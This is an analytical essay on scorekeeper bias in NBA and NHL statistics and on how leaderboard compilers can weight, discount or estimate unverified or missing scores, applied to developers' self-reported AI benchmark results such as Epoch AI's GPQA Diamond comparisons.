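Van Bommel said in theScore's *How much does scorekeeper bias affect NBA box scores?* that the study contained no evidence of intent. Rebounds provide a stronger hint of intent. According to Temple University's *Do NBA scorekeepers pad stats?*, George Diemer and co-authors studied each team's top two rebounders from 2000–01 to 2017–18 and found that only home scorekeepers pushed players who were close to ten rebounds into double digits. Player effort is an unlikely explanation, because a player who chases his tenth rebound harder than his ninth would presumably do so on the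 road too.

### What an adjustment removes

Van Bommel and Bornn used the second model to recalculate each player's season total. Their full adjustment removes the estimated effect of the crews, but it also removes the effects of the passer's identity and position, which matters a great deal for some players.

| Player | Recorded assists | Change if only crew effects are removed | Change after full adjustment | League rank before and after full adjustment |
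|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Hayward (Utah) | 287 | +25 | +28 | 46th, 36th |
| LeBron James | 505 | −14 | −30 | 10th, 13th |
| Chris Paul | 729 | −10 | −35 | 4th, 4th |
| Ricky Rubio | 645 | +7 | −31 | 5th, 5th |

theScore reported the full adjustment as the number of assists that scorekeepers had given or taken away, which made Rubio the second most favoured player in the league. His home crew had in fact cost him about seven. Most of his reduction came from the model's finding that his passes became assists more often than similar passes by other players. That could mean crews favour well-known passers, or it could mean Rubio passed better in ways the cameras didn't capture, and van Bommel and Bornn left both possibilities open. I​f the second is right, the full adjustment takes away some of the skill that a ranking of passers is supposed to measure. Removing only the crew effects is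 safer.

Adjustments also go out of date. Daily Thunder's *NBA scorekeepers, inflated stats and the Thunder* quotes a Deadspin interview in which Rucker said Utah's crew was openly liberal with assists in Stockton's day. By 2015–16 the crew was the stingiest in the league, so a correction based on the old crew would have made Hayward's total less accurate. Outsiders can't easily check the newer correction, because the tracking data behind it are proprietary.

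### Giveaways in hockey

Hockey crews disagree far more. Schuckers and Macdonald (2014), in *Accounting for Rink Effects in the National Hockey League's Real Time Scoring System*, studied the six seasons from 2007–08 to 2012–13. They estimated how each rink's count of an event compared with the league average, after allowing for the two teams, the score and home advantage. They called a rink's effect persistent only if it was in the same direction in at least five of the six seasons and passed further significance tests. In the table, 1 is the league average for a rink, and the last column compares home teams with visitors.

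| Event | Lowest persistent rink effect | Highest persistent rink effect | Rinks with a persistent effect | Home rate relative to visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaways | 0.14 (Columbus) | 2.17 (Edmonton) | 18 | 1.68 |
| Takeaways | 0.21 (Pittsburgh) | 1.94 (New York Islanders) | 17 | 1.54 |
| Blocked shots | 0.54 (New Jersey) | 1.27 (Montréal) | 15 | 1.05 |
| Hits | 0.59 (New Jersey) | 1.30 (Los Angeles) | 12 | 1.11 |
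| Shots on goal | 0.96 (St. Louis) | 1.03 (Florida) | 2 | 1.05 |

The same kind of crew records every statistic in this table. The shot counts are nearly consistent, but the giveaway counts are close to useless for comparing players at different rinks. The National Hockey League (NHL) defines a giveaway as an unforced error that loses the puck, and a takeaway as winning the puck from an opponent. The fan site OilersNation argues that both statistics are deeply flawed. Distrust of the scorekeepers would be a poor reason to discard their shot counts too.

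Home crews charged their own teams with 68% more giveaways than visitors, which favouritism can't easily explain because giveaways count against a player. Home teams also received 54% more takeaways, which count in a player's favour. Both gaps probably arise because a crew can often record the same loss of the puck as either one player's error or another player's steal, and tends to name the home player. When Schuckers and Macdonald added each team's takeaways to its opponents' giveaways, the gap between home teams and visitors shrank to about 3%. Merging the categories did less to reduce the differences between rinks, 20 of which still had persistent effects.

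To correct those differences, Schuckers and Macdonald divided each event by the effect of the rink where it happened, so a hit in Los Angeles counts as 0.77 of a hit. For the 2012–13 season, the adjustment raised François Beauchemin of Anaheim from 111 blocked shots to 133, and from tenth in the league to first.

The method works less well at the extremes. Each giveaway recorded in Columbus would count as seven, so a third giveaway would raise a player's adjusted total from 14 to 21. Although the average would be right, the individual totals would be mostly noise. When comparing individual players, it makes more sense to leave giveaways out than to correct them.

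Some statistics need no correction. Analysts often judge a hockey team by its share of all the shot attempts in its games. Adjusting for rinks moved Los Angeles's share from 56.30% to 56.28%, because a crew that overcounts attempts does so for both teams and the errors cancel. Errors cancel only when they affect both sides equally. The airline help-desk grader described earlier skipped many more of one scaffold's conversations than the other's, so running both through the same system didn't make the comparison fair.

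### The NBA's auditor

The NBA tried auditing instead. The Ringer's *The NBA's Home-Court Assist Advantage Is No More* reports that in 2017–18 the league added a statistics auditor who watches games from a replay centre in New Jersey and reviews doubtful plays during breaks. The auditor recommends changes, but the arena crew decides whether to make them.

For decades, the share of baskets with an assist was 5 to 8% higher for home teams than for visitors. In the three seasons after the auditor arrived, it was about 2% higher. The differences between arenas also fell to their lowest level on record.

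The auditor probably caused only part of this decline. The home advantage had already fallen to 3 or 4% for most of the 2010s, and it fell only another percentage point or two after the auditor arrived. By then every arena had tracking cameras, and fans were checking box scores against video online. Lacis mentions that Reddit users had got the league to reverse some players' statistics. The timing is also a little uncertain, since the league told Yahoo Sports that real-time auditing began in 2018–19.

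Still, the pattern of the old bias suggests that review should help. A 2015 analysis by Seth Partnow, cited by The Ringer, found that crews treated home and visiting passers alike when the shot came within half a second of the pass, but favored the home passer more the longer the receiver held the ball. A second opinion is most useful on plays where the receiver holds the ball longer.

The home bias in blocks fell almost to zero after the auditor arrived, then rose sharply early in the 2019–20 season, with the auditor still in place. The rise may have been partly chance, since the figures covered only part of that season. According to Haberstroh, home teams had 135 more blocks than visitors in the 2023–24 season, about one extra every nine games. In the 1980s the difference was around 800 a year. Even a perfect audit might leave some gap, because teams may well defend better at home.

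### Jaren Jackson Jr. and Michael Jordan

The Grizzlies moved to Memphis in 2001, and their scorekeeping was in the news again in January 2023. A Reddit user accused the Memphis scorekeeper of "posting fraudulent numbers" for Jaren Jackson Jr., then the betting favourite for Defensive Player of the Year. According to Defector's *Getting To The Bottom Of Jaren Jackson Jr.'s So-Called "Blocks"*, the accusation was based on Jackson's first 32 games of the season, in which 66 of his 101 blocks and 22 of his 32 steals came in the 16 games at home. The post also listed seven plays on which Jackson appeared to receive credit he hadn't earned.

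The accusation affected betting before anyone had tested it. CBS Sports' *Grizzlies, Jaren Jackson Jr. stat controversy, explained* reports that Caesars Sportsbook stopped offering odds on the award and that bettors elsewhere moved to other candidates. The NBA replied that independent auditors review every decision during games, and that the crew had scored all seven plays within the rules. According to NBC Sports' *NBA refutes viral Reddit post claiming conspiracy*, the videos mainly showed that fans misunderstood those rules. For example, a defender who tips the ball away can earn a steal even if a teammate picks it up.

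An outside review was more useful evidence than the league's defense of its own system. Kevin O'Connor of The Ringer watched all 66 home blocks in slow motion from several angles and judged that three were wrongly credited. Without those three, 63 of 98 blocks came at home, or 64% instead of 65%, so false credits cannot explain the gap.

Other statistics suggest that some of the gap between Jackson's home and road blocks was real. League-trained staff in New Jersey, who don't work for the Grizzlies, counted 11.9 contested shots and 1.9 deflections per game for him at home, compared with 10 and 1.3 on the road. These differences are smaller than the gap in blocks, which was nearly two to one, and luck may account for much of the rest. The Reddit user picked out Jackson because his numbers looked odd, and in a league with hundreds of players, a few will have lopsided records by chance. O'Connor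 watched only recorded blocks, so his review couldn't reveal any that road crews failed to record.

A similar pattern in an older record had a different explanation. Michael Jordan won the same award in 1987–88, when he was credited with 165 steals at home and 94 on the road. Haberstroh and Lacis separately reviewed recordings of six of the home games, and each counted 12 steals by Jordan, compared with the official total of 28. The box scores for those games were also inconsistent. A steal requires the other team to lose the ball while it is in play, so a team cannot have more steals than its opponents have turnovers of that kind, but the Chicago Bulls were credited with 59 steals from 41 such turnovers.

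The six games are strong evidence that the crew padded Jordan's statistics in those games, but weak evidence about the whole season, because Lacis was looking for Jordan's big defensive nights, when errors in his favour were most likely. Jordan's ratio of home steals to road steals was 1.8, slightly lower than Jackson's ratio of 1.9 for blocks, so the size of the gap between home and road did not distinguish the padded record from the sound one.

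A lopsided record is therefore a good reason to check a component rather than exclude it straight away. Discarding Jackson's home blocks would have removed 63 correct entries to get rid of three errors. His blocks were easy to check because the NBA's website has video of every one. Checking Jordan's numbers depended on old tapes traded by collectors, and the NBA told Yahoo Sports that it had no plans to verify them.

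### Scoring by camera

Cameras could make some of these decisions instead of the home team's staff, and both leagues now use them for other purposes. *NBA using 'automated officiating'* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a tracking system that helps with referees' calls and showed, for instance, that a last-second basket by LeBron James was well within the rules. For the 2025–26 season, the NBA and Amazon announced new statistics based on the movements of 29 parts of each player's body. One of them, the Defensive Box Score, identifies which defender is responsible for each attacker, according to Broadcast. The NHL publishes tracking data on skating speed, shot speed and how long the puck spends in different parts of the rink. These measures supplement the traditional statistics, and none of them determines whether a pass counts as an assist.

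Recording assists automatically would require a stricter definition. The NBA already counts "potential assists" by a fixed rule that requires the receiver to shoot within one dribble. That rule leaves the scoring crew no discretion, but it changes which plays count. Van Bommel and Bornn illustrate their method with a 2015 play in which Chris Paul passed to Blake Griffin, who had no defender within 13 feet, dribbled twice and scored in under two seconds. The Clippers' scorekeeper gave Paul an assist, as most fans would, but the play would not qualify under the one-dribble rule.

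## When to drop, discount or keep an unverified component

Correcting for the scoring crew makes sense for hockey's blocked shots but not for its giveaways, because the crews' errors in recording giveaways are too large compared with the real differences between players. The compiler of a leaderboard can use a small model to calculate this comparison and decide whether to drop an unverified score, reduce its weight or leave it alone.

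Suppose every AI model in a table has a true score u on some benchmark, and its developer reports u plus inflation. The inflation might come from generous test settings, picking the best of several runs, or exaggeration. The true scores have variance S (the average squared distance from their mean), and the inflation has variance B. Suppose for now that inflation is unrelated to ability, so developers of weak models inflate their scores no more, on average, than developers of strong ones.

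Inflated scores affect a leaderboard's ranking only if some developers inflate more than others. If every developer adds five points, the order of the models is the same whether or not the compiler subtracts them, so a benchmark can have badly inflated scores and still rank models correctly.

### Face value, exclusion and the best weight

The compiler starts every model at the average and moves it a fraction w of the way towards its reported score, after subtracting any inflation common to everyone. A weight of one takes the reported score at face value. A weight of zero leaves every model at the average, which is what exclusion amounts to. With ability and inflation both measured from their averages, the error for a model is w times its inflation minus (1 − w) times its ability, and the variance of that error is

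error variance = (1 − w)²S + w²B

The S term is real ability that the ranking leaves out, and the B term is inflation that it includes. Taking the component at face value gives an error variance of B, and excluding it gives S, so excluding it is better only when inflation varies more than ability. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, S/(S + B). The error variance at that weight is SB/(S + B), which is smaller than both S and B.

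| Treatment | Error variance when S = 16 and B = 9 | Error variance when S = 16 and B = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 9 | 36 |
| Exclusion | 16 | 16 |
| Best weight | 5.76 (weight 0.64) | 11.1 (weight 0.31) |

An S of 16 means true scores typically lie about four points from their average. Inflation typically lies three points from its average in the middle column and six points in the last column.

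Discounting the component at the best weight always gives a smaller error than dropping it or keeping it in full, but often not by much. Compared with the better of those two treatments, it reduces the error variance by 36% when B is 9 and by 31% when B is 36. The reduction can never exceed half, and it is only 9% if inflation varies ten times as much as ability. The effect on the total score is smaller. In the invented leaderboard, where the component carries 40% of the total, it adds a typical error of 1.6 points to the total when dropped and 1.3 points at the best weight, with B at 36. That difference could change the order of nearly tied models but would rarely matter otherwise.

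The weight matters only when the component is added to others. In a table that ranks models on this benchmark alone, every positive weight produces the same order. Even the badly inflated scores are better than no scores in such a table. If inflation follows a bell curve with a variance of 36, they put two models whose true scores are four points apart in the right order 68% of the time.

S should also include only the variation in ability that the verified components can't predict. Suppose true scores on the benchmark have a correlation of 0.9 with the rest of the total. The rest then predicts 81% of the variation, which cuts S from 16 to about 3. A compiler who drops the benchmark and estimates its scores from the other components has an error variance of about 3, compared with 9 for using the reported scores under the milder inflation. Dropping an unverified component therefore adds little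 error when verified components measure the same thing, but can add much more when no other component does.

### Estimating the weight

The growing weight that Tango described in the comments at FanGraphs is a version of the same formula. It credits a pitcher with this fraction of his results on balls in play:

weight = BIP / (BIP + 3,000)

BIP is the number of balls in play. A pitcher with 30 gets 1% of the credit, and one with 500, a full season for a starter, gets about 14%. The error here is luck instead of inflation, and luck averages out, so the variance it adds to a pitcher's hit rate is inversely proportional to the number of balls in play. If V is the variance of luck on a single ball and n is the number of balls, replacing B with V/n turns S/(S + B) into n/(n + V/S). So Tango's 3,000 is an estimate of V/S, the ratio of the variance from luck on one ball in play to the variance from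 real differences among pitchers.

A designer can estimate the weight by measuring the same competitors twice. If the two measurements share a true value and have unrelated errors of equal size, the correlation between them is S/(S + B), which is the best weight. For hits on balls in play, Tippett's correlations between seasons were .16 against the league and .09 against teammates, one above and one below Tango's 14%.

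This method fails when errors repeat. A pitcher often keeps the same ballpark and fielders from one year to the next, which is probably why the comparison with the league gave the higher correlation. Scorekeepers' bias in basketball also persisted between seasons. A developer that tests one model under generous settings will probably do the same with the next, so its reported scores could be highly consistent and still be inflated. To estimate B for self-reported scores, a compiler needs independent scores for at least some of the same models on the same benchmark. The spread of the gaps between the two sets of scores, after allowing for the independent tester's own error, shows how much inflation varies.

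The estimate doesn't have to be precise. Error variance rises with the square of the distance from the best weight, so any positive weight less than twice the best one gives a lower error variance than excluding the component. When B is 36, any positive weight up to 0.62 meets this condition. A weight of one half beats exclusion whenever the variance of inflation is less than three times that of ability.

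By Tango's formula, the best weight for balls in play as a measure of ability in a single season is about 14%, and a weight is more accurate than zero only if it is below twice that, or about 29%. Cameron was therefore right to reject half credit, but the lack of an exact fraction was a poor reason to choose zero, because 10% and 20% would both have been more accurate. Half credit becomes more accurate than zero after 1,000 balls in play, or about two seasons, and is the best weight at 3,000.

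### When a reported score carries no information

Inflation may well depend on ability. The developer of a disappointing model has more to hide, while the developer of the best model might be content to report what it measured. The best weight in general is

best weight = Cov(u, reported score) / Var(reported score)

This weight is the slope of the line that best predicts true scores from reported ones. The covariance in the numerator is positive when models with higher true scores tend to have higher reported scores. If C is the covariance between ability and inflation, the weight becomes (S + C)/(S + B + 2C).

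If S is again 16 and B is 36, but a model one point weaker gets half a point more inflation on average, then C is −8. The best weight falls from 0.31 to 0.22, and the error variance at that weight rises from 11.1 to 14.2. Most of the benefit of using the reported scores is gone, but they still help slightly.

The best weight is zero when C is −16. A model one point weaker then gets one point more inflation, so reported scores no longer rise with ability. This can happen only if inflation varies at least as much as ability. The best weight is also zero if developers made up the numbers. If C is below −16, the best weight is negative and a high reported score would count against a model, which no compiler could defend in public. Apart from these cases, and the trivial one in which the models don't differ, some positive weight is better than none.

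The economist Bengt Holmstrom proved a much more general result about contracts in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Suppose an employer can't see how hard an employee works and has to pay according to the outcome. A further signal can make both of them better off if, and only if, it contains information about effort that the outcome doesn't already provide. In one example, a repairman's machine may break down because of a part he doesn't control. Finding out which part failed allows a better contract than basing his pay only on how long the machine runs.

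Economists call this the informativeness principle. It covers even very noisy signals, so it seems to forbid exclusion in nearly every case where the signal costs nothing to obtain and use and the contract can use it in any form. Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may not help if the contract must take a simple form, such as a linear formula, and fixed weights restrict a leaderboard in this way. His model also assumes that the employee influences the signal only through effort and cannot separately falsify it.

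### When developers respond to the weight

A developer has more reason to inflate a score that counts for more. Suppose inflation is proportional to the weight, with a variance of 36 at full weight and 36w² at weight w. With S still at 16, the error variance becomes

error variance = 16(1 − w)² + 36w⁴

| Weight | Variance of inflation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.31 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
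| 0.49 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.57 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |

The minimum is at a weight near 0.49. A compiler who measured inflation while the component had full weight would have found a B of 36 and chosen a weight of 0.31. That discounts the component too heavily, because inflation shrinks when the weight does. If the compiler measured again and adjusted each year, the weight would go from 0.31 to 0.82, then to 0.40 and 0.74, and settle only slowly at about 0.57. This is a fixed point, meaning that the weight is the best response to the inflation it causes.

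The fixed point is still too high. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analysed this problem for cases such as a search engine ranking websites that try to improve their position. The formula above is a special case of their model. They proved that the most accurate weight is always positive and below any positive fixed point. Lowering the weight slightly from the fixed point barely reduces accuracy, because the fixed point is already the best weight for the existing data, but it reduces manipulation and so improves the data.

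The compiler has to commit to the lower weight of 0.49 in advance. Once developers have submitted their scores under that weight, inflation has a variance of only 8.5, and the best weight for those scores would be 0.65. If the compiler switches to 0.65, developers will expect the same next year and inflate their scores more.

Gaming alone does not justify excluding a component that would otherwise deserve a substantial weight. When ability and skill at gaming are unrelated, Frankel and Kartik's optimal weight is never below about 79% of the fixed-point weight, so anticipating gaming justifies a further cut of at most about a fifth. But both weights approach zero as manipulation becomes easier.

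These results depend on several assumptions. Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, and their designer cares only about accuracy. A designer who also cares about the effort entrants waste on gaming should choose a lower weight, and one who wants to encourage useful work may want a higher one. In their main model, gaming loses information only because entrants differ in how much they game. Benchmarks marked out of 100 also have a ceiling on scores, and Frankel and Kartik show that a ceiling can cause a loss even without such differences, because manipulated results bunch at the top.

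Weighting the components of a composite score is harder when entrants can manipulate some more than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models an intermediary that combines several such features into one number, as credit-scoring companies do. A borrower can improve a credit score by spreading purchases over several cards without becoming more likely to repay. In the model, the intermediary commits to a formula, the person being scored distorts each feature at a cost, and a reader who sees only the final score makes a decision.

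Ball proved that if the features' errors are unrelated to each other, every feature should keep a positive weight. The best score generally gives some features less weight than a reader would choose after seeing them, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, to keep the total correct on average. In one of his examples, two features are equally accurate apart from distortion. If people differ equally in their ability to distort each feature, solving his equations gives each a weight of about 0.32. If people differ twice as much in their ability to distort one, its weight falls to 0.27 and the other's rises to 0.35.

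That is a mild adjustment, even for a feature that is much more open to gaming. But some weights can be negative when errors are correlated, and Ball assumes that skill at distortion is unrelated to quality. He found that when the reader sees every feature, accuracy declines as people care more about the decision, which suggests that a leaderboard becomes harder to trust as it becomes commercially important.

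Publishing the components beside the total lets readers check the ranking. It also lets them undo the compiler's weights, which appears to conflict with Ball's result. But hiding the features in the example above improves accuracy by well under 1%, far too little to justify concealing the components from people who want to check the ranking.

### Effort that moves to what is measured

In all these models, ability is fixed. But a leaderboard also influences what developers work on, and economic theory does offer a case for giving a component no weight because of that influence.

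Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides his attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Teachers could also cheat. One in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

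In their model, the reward for a measured task should reflect the value of extra effort on it, minus the value of the effort it draws away from unmeasured tasks. If that loss is large enough, the best reward is zero, even when the employer can measure the task perfectly. They prove, for example, that a flat fee is the best contract for a building contractor when the customer can measure speed but not care or helpfulness. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, that attention to one task comes at the expense of the other, and that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

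Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. They argue that a bonus for this year's results would tempt a manager to neglect the long-term value of the business, which a franchisee owns and therefore protects.

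In Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof, the task with zero incentive pay is the one the employer can measure, so the proof does not support excluding unverified components. Suppose a leaderboard drops an unverified test of how safely models handle dangerous requests and gives its weight to verified tests of coding. Developers now have more reason to move effort from safety to coding. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument favours weakening the reward for coding as well. A compiler might do that by publishing broad tiers instead of exact ranks, so that a small gain on a verified test no longer earns a higher place.

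Keeping the unverified test may not solve the problem either. A developer can respond to the test's weight by making the model safer or by reporting a better number, and if misreporting is easier, most of the reward goes to inflated scores. The case for keeping the test is strongest when real improvement takes little more effort than faking it.

### Reasons to choose zero anyway

A compiler who knows all this can still sensibly exclude a component when nobody has independent results for even a few of the entrants, because there is then no way to tell whether the best weight is 0.6 or 0.06. A guess of 0.3 beats exclusion if the best weight is 0.6, but does much worse than exclusion if it is 0.06. With S at 16, a best weight of 0.06 implies a B of about 250, and a weight of 0.3 would produce an error variance of about 30, compared with 16 for exclusion.

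The most accurate method would give each developer its own weight, S/(S + B), with B estimated from that developer's record, but this would also invite disputes. The compiler would in effect be publishing an estimate of how unreliable each company is, and would have to defend it every time the table changed. Tango's percentages also differed from pitcher to pitcher, but they depended only on a count of balls in play. Using a single weight for everyone would avoid singling out companies, but it would treat careful developers like careless ones.

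Dropping unverified components also gives people a rule they can understand. Tango, in the same comment that gave the formula for balls in play, argued that a transparent statistic was better than "a convoluted metric that few people can understand and get behind." A weight of zero is also easier to commit to than 0.49. A compiler who has announced that unverified scores never count is less likely to be talked into raising their weight after seeing impressive results.

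These reasons carry most weight when the calculated loss is small. Losing a quarter of a point in the total is reasonable if it avoids an annual argument. If the component is the table's only evidence about an important ability, the loss is much larger and it makes more sense to pay for some checking. Holmstrom points out that employers can save money by checking at random or only after a bad outcome, and that such checks are still useful. A leaderboard compiler could likewise re-run a random sample of self-reported scores and use the results to set the weight for the rest.

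### Scores that nobody reported

Developer C in the invented leaderboard published no result for the self-reported benchmark. C's independent score of 74 contributes 44.4 points to its total, and the compiler must decide how to handle the remaining 40% of the weight. Models A and B total 78.0 and 76.8.

| Treatment of the missing result | C's total | C's place |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 44.4 | Third |
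| Give its weight to the independent score | 74.0 | Third |
| Fill in the others' average, 84 | 78.0 | Level with A for first |

Counting the result as zero gives C a strong reason to publish, but zero is a very poor estimate of how good the model is. The rule also punishes a small company that couldn't afford the test as severely as one that hid a bad result.

Reweighting in effect fills the gap with the model's own average on everything else, which is 74 for C. This is less neutral than it looks, because C's developer gains by publishing any result above 74 and withholding any result below it. If A had privately scored 65 on the missing benchmark, publishing that score would lower its total from 70 to 68.

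The incentive to withhold scores is worse on hard benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark carries 40% of the total, and C scores 35 on it while nobody else scores above 30. Publishing the best result would reduce C's total from 74.0 to 58.4. Converting scores to a common scale first, for instance by measuring how far each one lies from the benchmark's average, removes this distortion, but a developer would still gain by withholding any score below its model's usual standard.

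Filling in a missing score with the average of the published ones can be even worse. If B's developer withdrew its 78, A's 90 would be the only published result, and the compiler would give it to both B and C. Their totals would rise to 81.6 and 80.4, while A would stay on 78.0 and finish last despite being the only one to publish a result. B and C would also receive any inflation in A's 90, so inflation that wouldn't affect the order if everyone reported could change it when some developers don't report.

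### Why silence doesn't always mean a bad result

Readers who think about developers' motives shouldn't treat a missing result as average. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

Suppose five developers have results of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and readers assume that anyone who doesn't publish has the average score of those who don't. If nobody publishes, readers assume 70 for everyone, so the developers with 90 and 80 publish. The average of the other three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 also publishes. Only the 50 remains unpublished, and readers can infer it. A compiler who applied this reasoning would give a missing score the worst plausible value, and developers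 would then have no reason to withhold a better one.

The chain depends on several conditions that leaderboards often fail to meet. The most important is that a developer can stay silent but can't lie. If nobody can check the results, the developer who scored 50 can report 90. The argument therefore applies to results an auditor would confirm, or to records a company could open to inspection, and it helps little with ordinary self-reported scores.

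Readers must also know that the developer has a result to withhold. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and any result between 50 and 90 was equally likely. Developers with 70 or more still publish, but those with 50 or 60 can stay silent because readers can't tell them from developers that never ran the test. Readers who reason correctly will estimate a silent developer's score at about 66, well above what those two developers scored.

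A developer with a fairly good result may also decide not to publish it, because an audit takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets, and a slightly higher place isn't worth that. Many readers don't infer that a missing result is bad, or they see only a total in which the compiler has already replaced it with an average.

A pessimistic estimate for a missing result is thus fair when the developer could easily have produced a verifiable one. The same test applies when a safety index grades a company that discloses nothing. The estimate is much less fair to a model released before the benchmark existed. In the invented leaderboard, filling C's gap with the lowest published result, 78, would give it a total of 75.6 and third place. This is less harsh than assigning zero, and it still gives C's developer a reason to publish any higher result.

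### Giving a range of ranks

A compiler who can't defend any single estimate can report every rank the evidence allows. C is first if its missing result is above 84, second if between 81 and 84, and third if below 81. Readers who know something about C can judge which is most likely.

The same approach works for inflated scores. A stays ahead of B unless A's reported score is inflated by at least three points more than B's. The table below shows the possible totals and ranks under two limits on how much the other reported scores may be inflated, assuming C's missing result lies between 60 and 95.

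| Model | Total, inflation up to 2 points | Possible places | Total, inflation up to 10 points | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.2–78.0 | 1–2 | 74.0–78.0 | 1–3 |
| B | 76.0–76.8 | 2–3 | 72.8–76.8 | 1–3 |
| C | 68.4–82.4 | 1–3 | 68.4–82.4 | 1–3 |

If inflation could be as high as ten points, the evidence isn't enough to rank the three models, so putting any of them first would be unjustified. If inflation is at most two points, A is certainly ahead of B, but C could still beat both.

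Ranges also require assumptions, because somebody has to choose the limits, though "no more than ten points" is easier to defend than a weight of 0.31. Ranges show which ranks are possible but not which are likely, and they can overstate the uncertainty. If A and B used the same generous settings and both gained ten points, A would still be ahead, even though the ranges in the table overlap. A compiler who knows that developers share a practice should compare the models in pairs.

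Most readers will still want a ranked list, and sorting by the lowest possible total gives developers a good reason to provide evidence. With the ten-point limit, the order is A, B, C. C's developer could raise C's lowest total by publishing any result above 70, even an unverified one. If an auditor confirmed B's 78, B's lowest total would rise from 72.8 to 76.8, moving it into first place with no change to the model or the claim.

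## Developers' self-reported capability scores

Epoch AI has compared developers' own scores with independent ones on a well-known benchmark. Leaderboard compilers need this evidence to decide how much weight to give self-reported scores, but on most other benchmarks almost nobody has repeated anyone else's tests.

### Eight scores on a science test

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers, ran the test itself, and compared its results with the published scores.

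| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

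For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error (the typical size of the random error in Epoch AI's score) and calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. By convention, a difference is significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The two largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, would each arise by chance 32% of the time, so none of the eight is significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence of majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and the developer marks only its most common answer.

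This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test could reliably detect only large gaps. A gap is significant if it exceeds about twice its standard error, a threshold of 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The test would miss a true gap of exactly that size half the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting inflation only if the true gap were 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within 2.5 points of each other, so inflation far too small for the test to detect reliably could decide which of them ranks first.

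Taken together, the models provide weak evidence of mild inflation in developers' scores. Of the seven GPQA scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. This excludes Mistral, which had not published a score; Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. If honest errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high about 6% of the time. If the seven errors are independent, the data are consistent with average inflation of anywhere from zero to about three points.

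The standard errors may also be the wrong measure for judging these gaps. The 3.2 points for DeepSeek R1 is the result of treating the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would move both scores together without changing the gap. The gaps in the table average 1.4 points, which is smaller than errors of two or three points would usually produce even if every developer were honest. Comparing the answers question by question would be a more precise test, but developers would have to release their logs. On the other hand, the standard errors leave out chance variation in the developer's score, because Epoch AI's method treats the published score as exact even if the developer ran the test only once.

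The developers' scores and Epoch AI's independent scores rank all eight models in the same order. Epoch AI did not test for this, but it should matter most to a compiler. In the terms of the previous section, Epoch AI's scores have a variance of about 140 and the gaps between the two sets of scores have a variance of about 2.7, so the best weight is 0.98. However, much of that 140 comes from the wide spread between old and new models. Among the top three, the variance of Epoch AI's scores is less than 2, and the same gaps would reduce the best weight to about 0.4. Self-reported scores on this benchmark are therefore good for separating strong models from weak ones but not much use for telling the leaders apart.

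How far this extends beyond GPQA Diamond is unclear. Epoch AI included only one model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's entry is Opus 4.1, so the table omits the ten-point gap, more than three standard errors, that Epoch AI found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPQA Diamond also has one of the simplest formats of any AI benchmark, since the model reads a question and picks a letter. Even so, the harness can greatly affect weak models' scores. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

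### What 102,000 published results add

Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger and messier collection of 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their headline percentages look far worse than Epoch AI's, but each has a different denominator.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairings of a model and a benchmark |
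| Parties' scores differed by more than 5% | 7.2% | The 1.8% of those pairings, about 900, with several parties |
| Organisations' scores differed by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups of results for the same model and metric |
| At least one basic setting for a rerun was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a specific metric |

The apparent contradiction between the 7.2% and the 51.9% probably arises because two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark but report different metrics, or different parts of the benchmark, so their scores can't be compared. The 181 groups include only cases where a comparison was possible. They are not a random sample, so they don't show that half of all AI scores fail to replicate. Outsiders are more likely to repeat a test that is popular, cheap to run or already in dispute.

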